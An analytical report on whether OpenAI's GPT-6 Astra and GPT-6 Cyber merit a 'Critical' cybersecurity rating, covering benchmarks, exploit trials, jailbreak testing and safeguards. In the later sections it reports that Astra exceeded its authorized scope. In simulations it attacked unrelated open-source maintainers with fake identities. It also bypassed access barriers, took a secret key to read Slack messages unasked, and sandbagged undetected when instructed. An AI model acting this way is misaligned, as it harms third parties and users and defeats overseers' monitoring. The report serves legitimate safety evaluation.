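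A model can do everything SRE-Bench tests without exploiting anything. Astra's score still matters for the rating because OpenAI gave the model source code in its supervised trials, and attackers often don't have the source code of their targets. The score makes it more plausible that Astra could also attack closed-source products.

Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's other internal test, requires a model to both find flaws and exploit them. Its 22 challenges use software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems: runtimes, which execute code; parsers, which read files; and proxies, which control what traffic may leave a network. The model receives the source code and has to recover a protected flag. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra solved four of the five runtime challenges, but only five of the 14 for parsers and one of the three for proxies.

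All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so most of Astra's solutions cannot have come from its training data. These results are therefore better evidence for a Critical rating than the perfect score on ExploitBench. But each target was only a single layer of defence. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these layers, because it also places runtimes inside containers and hardened virtual machines, which Astra did not have to break through.

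### The two supervised trials

The case for Critical rests mainly on two trials that OpenAI's security experts supervised. Researchers who use AI agents to look for vulnerabilities normally choose where to attack, contribute ideas and steer the agent away from dead ends. In these trials, the experts monitored safety and validated the results, but OpenAI did not allow them to share knowledge with Astra or influence its choice of research directions.

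Astra received the target's source code and builds, a few common research tools, and a prompt stating the goal. It had web access and ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with up to 64 subagents to share the work. OpenAI has not named the products or explained how the exploits worked, because some systems may still be unpatched.

The first target was a widely used browser. In 29 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. When the browser opened a web page file, the exploit could run commands on the computer.

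The experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the security mitigations in the version people use. A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, for example by placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. An exploit that works without a mitigation may fail once it is on. Astra's first success therefore showed that it could find flaws and chain them together, but not that it could defeat a browser with all its mitigations on.

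OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. This is the result that counts towards the Critical rating. Astra needed that long even though it already had a working exploit for the weaker build, so the missing mitigations probably made that build noticeably easier to exploit.

The second target was the kernel, or core, of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the latest source code and wrote a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined multiple flaws in this attack, but according to the system card published two days later, the finished exploit used one flaw.

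The operating-system exploit works only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. A browser exploit could provide that access, but OpenAI does not report that Astra combined the two in one attack. After the trials, Astra wrote vulnerability reports and patches, and OpenAI disclosed the flaws to the maintainers.

### Irregular's results on real systems

Irregular ran Astra on FrontierCyber, its benchmark of current software and hardware. According to *FrontierCyber*, Irregular sets up real phones, databases and online services without planting flaws in them. It gives the model only a starting position and an objective, such as reading a phone's contacts from its browser. To prove it succeeded, the model must recover a hidden value that it can obtain only by reaching the objective. Most challenges require the model to find an unknown flaw, but some use older versions with known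 flaws.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular tested both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark. A fair comparison requires this because software changes and previously unknown flaws become public. For the same reason, Sol's 34 successes are not comparable to its 19 out of 197 in Irregular's earlier tests.

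Irregular has to predict how difficult these challenges are, because nobody knows in advance how hard they are or even whether they can be solved. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the predictions seem to be only a rough guide.

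Astra's successes included serious attacks on widely used software. It found a previously unknown flaw in the latest version of a popular open-source database and used it to run code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them. It also ran code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Under ordinary settings, a full attack would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox. Among these tests, Astra therefore fully compromised a hardened browser only in OpenAI's supervised trial.

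On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. But in a separate set of shorter tasks, Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%.

Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems. It also reported that Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

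### Testing the evidence against the definition

| Requirement for Critical | Evidence that Astra meets it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Route one: finds zero-days and develops working exploits | Both supervised trials, Sandbox Bench and Irregular's tests | Nothing important |
| Route one: "all severity levels" | Results range from altering text messages to taking full control of a computer | The published successes on hardened targets are all severe |
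| Route one: "many" systems | Successes against browsers, databases, phones and an operating system | OpenAI describes only two hardened targets |
| Route one: "hardened real-world critical systems" | A stable browser release and a hardened operating-system kernel | Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets |
| Route one: no human intervention | Experts gave no technical guidance | They had to ask Astra to attack the stable browser release |
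| Route two: a complete, novel attack | Zero-day exploits in both trials; 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios | OpenAI reports no complete attack on a well-defended organisation |
| Route two: hardened targets and only a high-level goal | Both trials began with a stated goal and ended in a working exploit | Astra also received source code, and attacked single products in a lab |

OpenAI has not demonstrated exploits at every severity level, but this gap is minor, because a model that can take control of a hardened computer can presumably also develop less damaging exploits. Whether the targets were "critical" is harder to say, because the definition does not explain the word. Browsers and operating systems are less obviously critical than power stations, but hospitals, banks and governments depend on them.

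The request to attack the stable release was technically a human intervention, but it changed only Astra's target and included no guidance on how to proceed. OpenAI could have avoided it by checking the build first, and Astra needed no such correction in the operating-system trial. This requirement therefore seems to be met in substance.

OpenAI does not say which route Astra satisfied. The summary in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) uses the phrase "many well-protected systems", which is close to the first route. The second route, which omits "many", may be easier to defend. OpenAI's explanation beside the definition gives attacks that use new zero-days as an example of novel operations. By that standard, the browser trial was a novel attack on a hardened target, and Astra carried it out from a stated goal.

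It is hard to say whether this was "end-to-end", because an exploit is usually one step in a longer attack. CyScenarioBench tests such sequences, but Irregular reported no success on fully hardened targets, and Astra made negligible progress on evading detection.

Some of Astra's behaviour in other tests suggests it can devise broader strategies. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that outside evaluators saw it create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks on the people who maintain open-source software. These simulated attempts fall far short of a successful attack on a hardened organisation.

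### Whether two trials amount to "many"

OpenAI's reading requires generalising from two hardened targets to many, and there are good reasons to do so. Major browsers and operating systems are harder to attack than most software because developers and security researchers examine them closely. Astra defeated both targets in less than two days each, without expert help. It also succeeded against many other kinds of software in Sandbox Bench and Irregular's tests, although that software had fewer defences. OpenAI also treats its results as a minimum estimate of Astra's abilities.

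The objection is that two trials are not "many", and that the outside tests do not make up for the missing trials. Irregular's negative result was on the kind of target that separates Critical from High. OpenAI has also not published how often Astra failed in the company's own trials, and two successes in two attempts would be much stronger evidence than two in ten. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" long evaluations, but describes only the browser and operating-system successes. There may have been further successes, since the launch announcement refers to hardened "browsers" and "operating-systems" in the plural.

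Irregular's result does not contradict OpenAI's, because the two tested Astra under different conditions. Irregular gave it no public internet access, whereas OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 subagents, and let the browser trial run for 41 hours in total. Failures are also harder to interpret because Astra can underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed it to do so and hide it, monitors mostly missed it. There is no evidence that Astra did this in Irregular's tests, but a failed attempt is still weaker evidence about its abilities than a successful exploit.

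However, both decisive successes come from OpenAI's own staff and involve unnamed products. Withholding the details is sensible while the flaws may be unpatched, but it prevents outside experts from checking how hardened the targets were.

The published evidence shows that Astra can defeat some hardened systems on its own, and makes it likely that it could defeat many. It does not show the latter directly, so saying that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold is somewhat stronger than the public record supports. The rating was still reasonable, because OpenAI's framework calls for a judgement based on all the evidence, and testing dozens of hardened products first would have required developing many dangerous exploits. A more cautious finding would also have changed little, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August because of doubt alone.

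## The safeguards OpenAI set for a "Critical" model

OpenAI planned its protections for Astra around two ways the model could cause severe harm. A malicious person could use it to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems, or to carry out a whole attack. Astra could also cause such harm on its own by taking an action nobody had authorized. The second risk exists inside OpenAI's research clusters as well as among customers, as the Hugging Face incident had already shown with other models.

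For misuse, OpenAI planned against three catastrophic scenarios:

- Someone develops a "wormable" exploit, one that can spread from machine to machine, for a widely used system.
- An attacker disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Intruders get into international financial systems and cause billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI had used the same three scenarios for GPT-5.6 in July, but expected that model to help only a little with them. It argued that mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminal gangs lacked the skills, staff, hardware or money for such operations, and that GPT-5.6's "broad but shallow" abilities did not necessarily remove those obstacles. It also worried about moderately skilled people attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems. For Astra, OpenAI assessed attacks on hardened targets by both small groups and well-funded ones.

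Another reason OpenAI gave the public broad access in July was that it thought access helped defenders more than attackers, since its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It warned that this advantage might shrink. Within two months, Astra's exploits against a stable browser release and a hardened kernel had greatly weakened the argument.

OpenAI also broadened the range of jailbreaks it treats as dangerous. In July it had focused on universal jailbreaks, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one has to do more work and gets worse results. For Astra, OpenAI still gives priority to reusable jailbreaks but also tracks single-task failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm. This change is sensible for a model that can do more on its own. OpenAI's threat model also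 includes attackers who split an operation into harmless-looking requests across several accounts or take over a trusted user's account.

### Controls inside OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its internal controls first because of the July breach and then because of the suspected Critical rating. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August, it also paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

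On 18 August a significant number of these workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Ten days later it restarted its large reinforcement learning run but kept some smaller experimental runs paused. The pauses delayed the model, but OpenAI continued to train and test Astra wherever the work met the new requirements.

After the breach, OpenAI introduced stronger isolation for model-written code and for other software that a model's output might compromise. It designed the network controls so that a break-in at one point is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights, and began automating simulated attacks on its own barriers. The strictest rules cover Astra, specialist cyber models and all other cybersecurity work,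 so they also apply to some models rated High.

Isolation does not help if someone steals a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The thief could then run Astra without OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI therefore encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened the rules on who may access them.

Monitoring changed the most. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and main training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. After the breach, it began monitoring additional training and evaluation runs. For Astra, it now requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, for any purpose.

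Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, that it writes. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

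OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, on top of the 30 minutes staff have to rule out a false alarm. That should be fast enough to interrupt an attack like Astra's first browser exploit, which took 29 hours to develop, but it may be too slow to stop an agent from deleting data or copying a password.

OpenAI also added a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which Astra models must pass before internal use. Use of a model that passes is restricted for a period before staff more widely can use it as a coding agent. This is the clearest change from February, when OpenAI relied on monitoring its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex after the fact. The card does not specify a pass mark or which tests count towards the decision, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the requirement is.

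### Protections against misuse in the public version

For the public release, OpenAI added to the safety system it had built for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first protection is the model's training. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, partly with simulated agent tasks based on real cybersecurity traffic, so that the model would learn to be safe in its actions as well as its replies. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks.

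On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to write prompts that defeated earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. About one prompt in twelve still succeeded, although the test covered only the model, without the product's other protections.

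Astra did not improve on every kind of request. OpenAI also scores responses from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe). Astra scored 0.970 on cybersecurity conversations from OpenAI's products, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983, and 0.997 on the most realistic simulated agent tasks, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.985. Astra's large gain was in resisting jailbreaks. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI treats as High rather than Critical, also made large gains, refusing 79.8% and 87.5% of the same jailbreak prompts.

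The second protection is stricter limits on what the model will help with for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Much security work is dual-use, meaning it can help attackers as well as defenders, and Astra normally assists with some of it. OpenAI trained the model to follow an alternative policy that rules out most of this work, which OpenAI can turn on for suspicious accounts. OpenAI's monitors also review more context for these users, which should help detect attacks spread across several conversations.

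Astra also has activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. They monitor a model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the answer stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The system then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. It uses them only for higher-risk cases.

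A two-stage misuse monitor, similar in design to the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, also checks all conversations. The second stage, a model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For people outside the trusted-access programme, the monitor also blocks large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploits that chain several flaws.

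The monitor misses some dangerous material. In July, the complete two-stage system caught 80.6% of cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI reports that the safety reasoner performs about as well for Astra as it did for GPT-5.5, so the reasoner does not seem to have improved much as the models became more dangerous. OpenAI depends on the other layers to catch what the reasoner misses.

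The last layer is enforcement against accounts, as with earlier models. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or restrict or ban the user. A company that builds a product on Astra can label requests with an identifier for each of its customers, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the company's other customers. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement is a coarse tool and that its automated systems may flag useful defensive work.

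### The misalignment monitor

All of these layers mainly guard against people misusing Astra. They are less suited to cases where an honest customer gives the model an ordinary task and it exceeds its instructions. For those cases, OpenAI added a second monitor based on the one it uses internally. It checks an agent's written reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation for behavior such as unauthorized access to sensitive data or destructive changes the user did not request.

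If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. In some products, including ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to read an explanation, check what the agent did and decide whether to continue. A stopped conversation generally cannot resume in the API, which developers use to build Astra into their own software. OpenAI suggests in *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* that developers give someone a way to review the agent's actions after a stop.

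The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may complete a harmful action before the monitor identifies it, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. The monitor can also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

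How much protection it gives depends on the interface:

| Interface | Does the monitor examine the work? | Can it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes; in some cases the user can resume |
| Responses API, when requests preserve the conversation's context | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, when they do not | Yes, but it cannot connect separate requests | No; it can only send an alert |
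| Chat Completions API | No | No |

In the Responses API, OpenAI can recognise a continuing conversation if the developer uses saved reasoning, a continuous connection called a WebSocket, or OpenAI's method of condensing long conversations. Otherwise, each request arrives separately, so the monitor may miss a problem that becomes visible only over many steps, and it cannot stop the conversation. Customers who have set up alerts can still receive them, but their own staff have to respond.

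OpenAI does not apply this monitor to the older Chat Completions API because Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. This makes the gap less serious, because the monitor is mainly for agents that plan and act over many steps. Other safety checks still apply to that API.

OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as the primary defence against misalignment and monitoring as a backup. It also found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

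### Testing the protections against misuse

OpenAI tested the safeguards against misuse by attacking them with automated systems and hiring outside firms to attack them. In July, it had tested the best universal jailbreak it could find on a set of practical cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and fell to zero after further changes. The result applied only to that jailbreak.

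For Astra, OpenAI repeated earlier attacks, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new methods. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a working exploit on the ExploitBench benchmark. But the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI introduced countermeasures and is still testing them.

One measured portion of this work took an estimated 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours. The figure counts only the computing time of the model under attack, not that of the models that wrote the attacks. It is lower than the 700,000 hours OpenAI reported in July, but this does not show that OpenAI tested Astra less, because the figure covers only part of the effort and OpenAI says its attacking models have become more efficient. The attackers could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies,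 which are hidden from ordinary users.

Four private firms then looked for jailbreaks. They had partial access to the safeguards' workings, including feedback on which stage had blocked a request. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get Astra to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI would then assess how much of its ability the model retained. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met the criteria. This is encouraging, particularly because the firms had more information than an ordinary attacker, but a jailbreak that fell short of the criteria might still be somewhat useful to a criminal.

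The card describes no jailbreak testing of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had been the most successful outside tester. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received before launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. Astra's safeguards may well be stronger, since the model itself resists jailbreaks much better. But without a comparable test, the clean result from the four firms is weaker evidence than it first appears.

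### Testing whether Astra stays within its limits

AISI tested whether Astra would take unauthorized actions. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of everything the model did, so Astra could not reach any real system.

Astra sometimes responded by attacking open-source projects unrelated to its assignment. It created fake identities and submitted malicious code, after first making legitimate contributions to win the developers' trust. OpenAI reports that Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it.

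The difference suggests that clear instructions help a great deal. But in a subset of runs especially likely to lead to such behaviour, Astra considered the permitted scope every time and still often exceeded it. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, some of which it recognised as automated.

On 28 September AISI reported that Astra attacked outside targets in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. Astra also often considered that its environment might be simulated. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the result is much less worrying. AISI could not yet tell how much that belief affected Astra's actions, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their scope.

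OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In one, it gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted an easier, unauthorized route to the answer in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted systems in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never tried to attack them. OpenAI did not train Astra on this trap, though it penalized cheating in other tasks.

Both sets of results can be true. OpenAI's test involved only two planted services, as the company points out, and AISI's gave Astra a different opportunity to overstep, on what looked like the open internet. Training that taught Astra to leave one kind of infrastructure alone may not have taught it to leave every kind alone.

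In other tests, Astra also respected limits more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not always. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one of Astra's violations, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

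Agents may be more likely to exceed these limits during long-running work. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. In one test, a dot worked through a series of tasks in which its permissions often changed without an explicit announcement. It committed moderately serious violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations.

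Low rates of bad behaviour are difficult to interpret if a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this suspicion in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned. The suspicion was less common in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, at 9.6%, and Astra's advantage over Sol remained after OpenAI excluded the affected cases. The replay is therefore better evidence that Astra has improved, although it covers only the work of OpenAI employees, which may differ from that of customers.

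### High and Critical safeguards compared

The table compares the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol in July with those for Astra at its release in September. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, it kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards for them.

| Safeguard | High: GPT-5.6 Sol | Critical: Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic scenarios | Three | The same three | Unchanged |
| Protection of model weights | Access limits and theft detection | Encrypted checkpoints and tighter access | Extended |
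| Isolation of research work | Gaps that the July breach exposed | Stronger sandboxes and separated networks | Extended |
| Internal monitoring | Coding agents and main training runs | All use of tools, with staff able to stop it | Extended |
| Alignment test before internal use | No blocking test reported | Model must pass | New |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Much more resistant to jailbreaks | Extended |
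| Stricter model refusals for risky accounts | No trained setting reported | Yes | New |
| Activation classifiers | Yes | Yes, retrained for Astra | Unchanged |
| Two-stage misuse monitor | Yes | Same design, with more context for risky accounts | Extended |
| Account enforcement | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Misalignment monitor for customers | None reported | Yes, with gaps in the API | New |

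## What GPT-6 Cyber can do and why it was rated "Critical"

OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training Astra further on security work, and released it two months after Astra. According to Shao, it was the company's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, after releases in April, June and August. As with GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI intended the training to improve the model's security skills and reduce its refusals. OpenAI says it also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set.

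OpenAI claims that the new model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, which implies that on some it does not.

### Why the rating follows from Astra's

The specialist line's rating rose one level in three months because Astra, a general model, met the Critical threshold. The rating measures ability regardless of refusals, so training Astra to refuse less could not change it.

GPT-6 Cyber could have been rated below Critical only if its extra training had weakened the abilities Astra already had. Specialist training sometimes does this. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. But a loss of that size would hardly stop a model from breaking into a stable browser release or a hardened kernel, as Astra had done. OpenAI would therefore almost certainly reach the same rating whether it carried Astra's over or tested the new model from scratch.

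The rating also doesn't measure how far GPT-6 Cyber has moved beyond Astra. Critical is the top level and has no upper limit, so a model that barely meets the definition gets the same rating as one that far exceeds it. In August OpenAI had to decide whether specialist training had pushed GPT-5.6-Cyber over a threshold, but GPT-6 Cyber had no higher threshold to cross. The benchmark results are more useful for judging what the training added.

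### More skilled, or only more willing?

OpenAI's clearest comparison uses ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. A comparison with the general models shows that much of that improvement comes from the newer base model.

| Generation | General model | Specialist model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
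| GPT-5.6 | Sol: 30.3% | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 | Astra: 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 points |

The score rose by 16.4 points between the two specialist models and by 12.1 points between the two general models, so about three quarters of the gain would have come from Astra without any specialist training. Specialist training added 6.1 points in this generation, compared with less than two in the previous one. If OpenAI used the same 869 challenges as in September, 6.1 points is about 53 additional exploits, more than chance would normally produce.

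Astra could have declined to attempt some of those 53 challenges. OpenAI's comparison score for Astra comes from running it with Daybreak Blue, the access tier that removes the cyber guardrails around a model for approved defenders. The model itself can still refuse. In August, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol would still refuse some requests under Daybreak Blue, such as a test attack on a production system, and that it had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to fix this.

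However, refusals probably explain little of the six-point difference, which mostly reflects greater skill at turning a known flaw into an exploit. Astra scored the same 42.4% in the tests OpenAI reported in September, which were run without production safeguards. Refusals also seem to have had little effect on ExploitGym scores in the previous generation. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with far more advanced security requests than Sol, yet their scores were almost equal. Either Sol attempted the exploit challenges without refusing, or OpenAI had suppressed its refusals for the test.

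Fewer refusals may matter more to a customer than the six points, because a model is useless for a job it refuses to do. A security team that moves from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber could do much better work even if the two models were equally capable.

### The Linux study

The day before the release, OpenAI published a much larger demonstration, in which it had built an automated system to search the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take over the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how agents called scouts and analysts look for flaws. Later stages check that each flaw is real, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch.

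The system reproduced 1,724 flaws, meaning it could trigger them on demand, and developed working exploits for 948 of them (55%). Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to Shao. The exploits included at least ten new techniques, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reported from Axios' coverage.

The model failed to exploit the other 776 flaws, but a stronger model, or the same one with more time, might exploit some of them.

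OpenAI says the run cost $1.2 million at the prices it charges developers. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts this at roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. The cost is about $2,000 per flaw if only previously unknown flaws are counted. These are averages over a very large search, and they leave out the salaries of the people who built the system. Still, an attacker needs only one good exploit and could stop after finding it. If flaws turn up at a fairly steady rate, a small criminal group with access to such a model could afford the computing needed to find a new way to take over a Linux machine.

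### How much the fivefold increase proves

In July, OpenAI had run a similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained exploits for 166 flaws. GPT-6 Cyber produced 5.7 times as many with the same research harness, the software that organises the agents' work. The gap between the models was much smaller on ExploitGym, where GPT-6 Cyber's score was 1.6 times Sol's.

The two results are compatible because in the Linux study a flaw counts only if the model finds it, reproduces it and exploits it, so improvements at each stage multiply. A model that was 1.8 times as successful at each of these three stages would produce almost six times as many exploits. ExploitGym tests only exploitation.

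But searching live software is a poor way to compare models. When Irregular introduced FrontierCyber, it warned that such searches are neither repeatable nor calibrated across models. Their results depend on the system chosen, the timing, the tools, the operator's set-up and luck. Using the same harness keeps one of these factors constant, but the kernel's code can still change between July and November, and a longer or more expensive search will find more flaws with any model.

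The ratio also compares a specialist model with a general model from the previous generation, so it combines the improvement from Sol to Astra with the effect of specialist training. On ExploitGym, the improvement from Sol to Astra was much larger than the effect of specialist training. The 948 exploits are good evidence of what GPT-6 Cyber can do, but they show little about how much its specialist training contributed.

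### Why local access matters

All 948 exploits perform local privilege escalation. Like Astra's operating-system exploit, they give full control, known as root privileges, to someone who can already run programs on the machine. The attacker might be an employee with an account, or might have stolen a password or broken into a web application running on the server.

In a remote compromise, the attacker starts without being able to run programs on the machine, and gains control by sending data over a network or luring someone to a web page. This is harder because the attacker can usually reach only a small part of the system from outside and knows less about its state. A local attacker can call many of the kernel's functions directly and try again when an attempt fails. Success at local escalation is therefore weaker evidence that a model could carry out a complete attack on a well-defended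 organisation, which is OpenAI's second route to a Critical rating.

The study bears more directly on the first route, zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. It is strong evidence of autonomy because OpenAI describes the process as autonomous, although people chose the target and built the harness. The 588 exploits for previously unknown flaws also clearly meet the zero-day requirement.

The study adds much less evidence of breadth than one might expect from its numbers, because "many" in the definition refers to systems, not flaws. Nearly a thousand flaws in one kernel show great depth against a single target. Although Linux runs on many kinds of machine, mastering its codebase does not show that a model can attack others. The exploits are also all of one type, and the total does not show how many would work against a hardened configuration like the one Astra defeated in its supervised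 trial.

Local exploits are still dangerous. On a server that many customers share, anyone who rents space has the access the exploit requires. In a longer attack, local escalation often turns a minor break-in into full control. OpenAI's results show that GPT-6 Cyber makes that step easier, so defenders who had counted on the kernel to contain an intruder have to assume that it may not.

### The Firefox flaws

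Firefox is a useful complement to Linux because a browser has to process whatever a web page sends it, so an attacker only needs someone to visit a malicious page. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. Bot Mutiny adds that the model supplied evidence and a reproducible test for the flaws, and showed that 30 known issues were more serious than earlier reports suggested. Developers with many bugs to fix prioritize them by severity, so those 30 corrections may have been nearly as useful as new discoveries.

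This result is easier to trust than OpenAI's benchmark scores because Mozilla assigned the severity ratings, and it has no obvious reason to exaggerate flaws in its own product. Crypto Briefing, as cited by Bot Mutiny, reported that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159. Such a credit confirms who reported a flaw, but not how much OpenAI's researchers guided the model, which matters because the "Critical" definition excludes human intervention.

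A reproducible test also doesn't prove that an attack would work. Irregular points out that the faulty code may not run when people use the product, that an attacker's data may never reach it, or that the flaw may not combine with others to cause harm. An attacker may also need a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. In principle, someone could combine a Firefox flaw with one of the Linux exploits to take over a computer whose user opened a web page. The number of flaws found in both makes that more plausible, but the Firefox findings are tests and the Linux exploits require local access, so the steps connecting them have yet to be demonstrated.

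### Irregular's near-tie

Irregular's November results are much less favorable to the specialist model. On an enlarged version of FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96. Neither model succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular did find that GPT-6 Cyber performed better on long tasks.

A gap of six challenges out of 288 is too small to show that the specialist model is worse. If every challenge were an independent trial, two equally good models would often differ by ten or more. The real margin of error is probably smaller, because both models faced the same challenges and many would be easy or impossible for either, but the result is still best treated as a tie. It does make it unlikely that specialist training greatly improved the model's success across real phones, databases and online services. Astra solved more than twice as many challenges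 as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a gain of that size would have been obvious.

Refusals may again be part of the explanation. For *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested Sol without the cyber protections that customers encounter. If it tested both GPT-6 models the same way, Astra's reluctance would have had little effect on its score, and GPT-6 Cyber would have lost one of its main advantages. The remaining difference would be in skill, and on this benchmark that difference was close to zero.

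OpenAI's own tests favoured GPT-6 Cyber, perhaps partly because they match its training more closely. ExploitGym gives the model a flaw and tests whether it can write an exploit, which is the specialist work OpenAI trained it to do. In FrontierCyber, the model must find its own path to an objective, so a small improvement in writing exploits will not help if it never finds a usable flaw.

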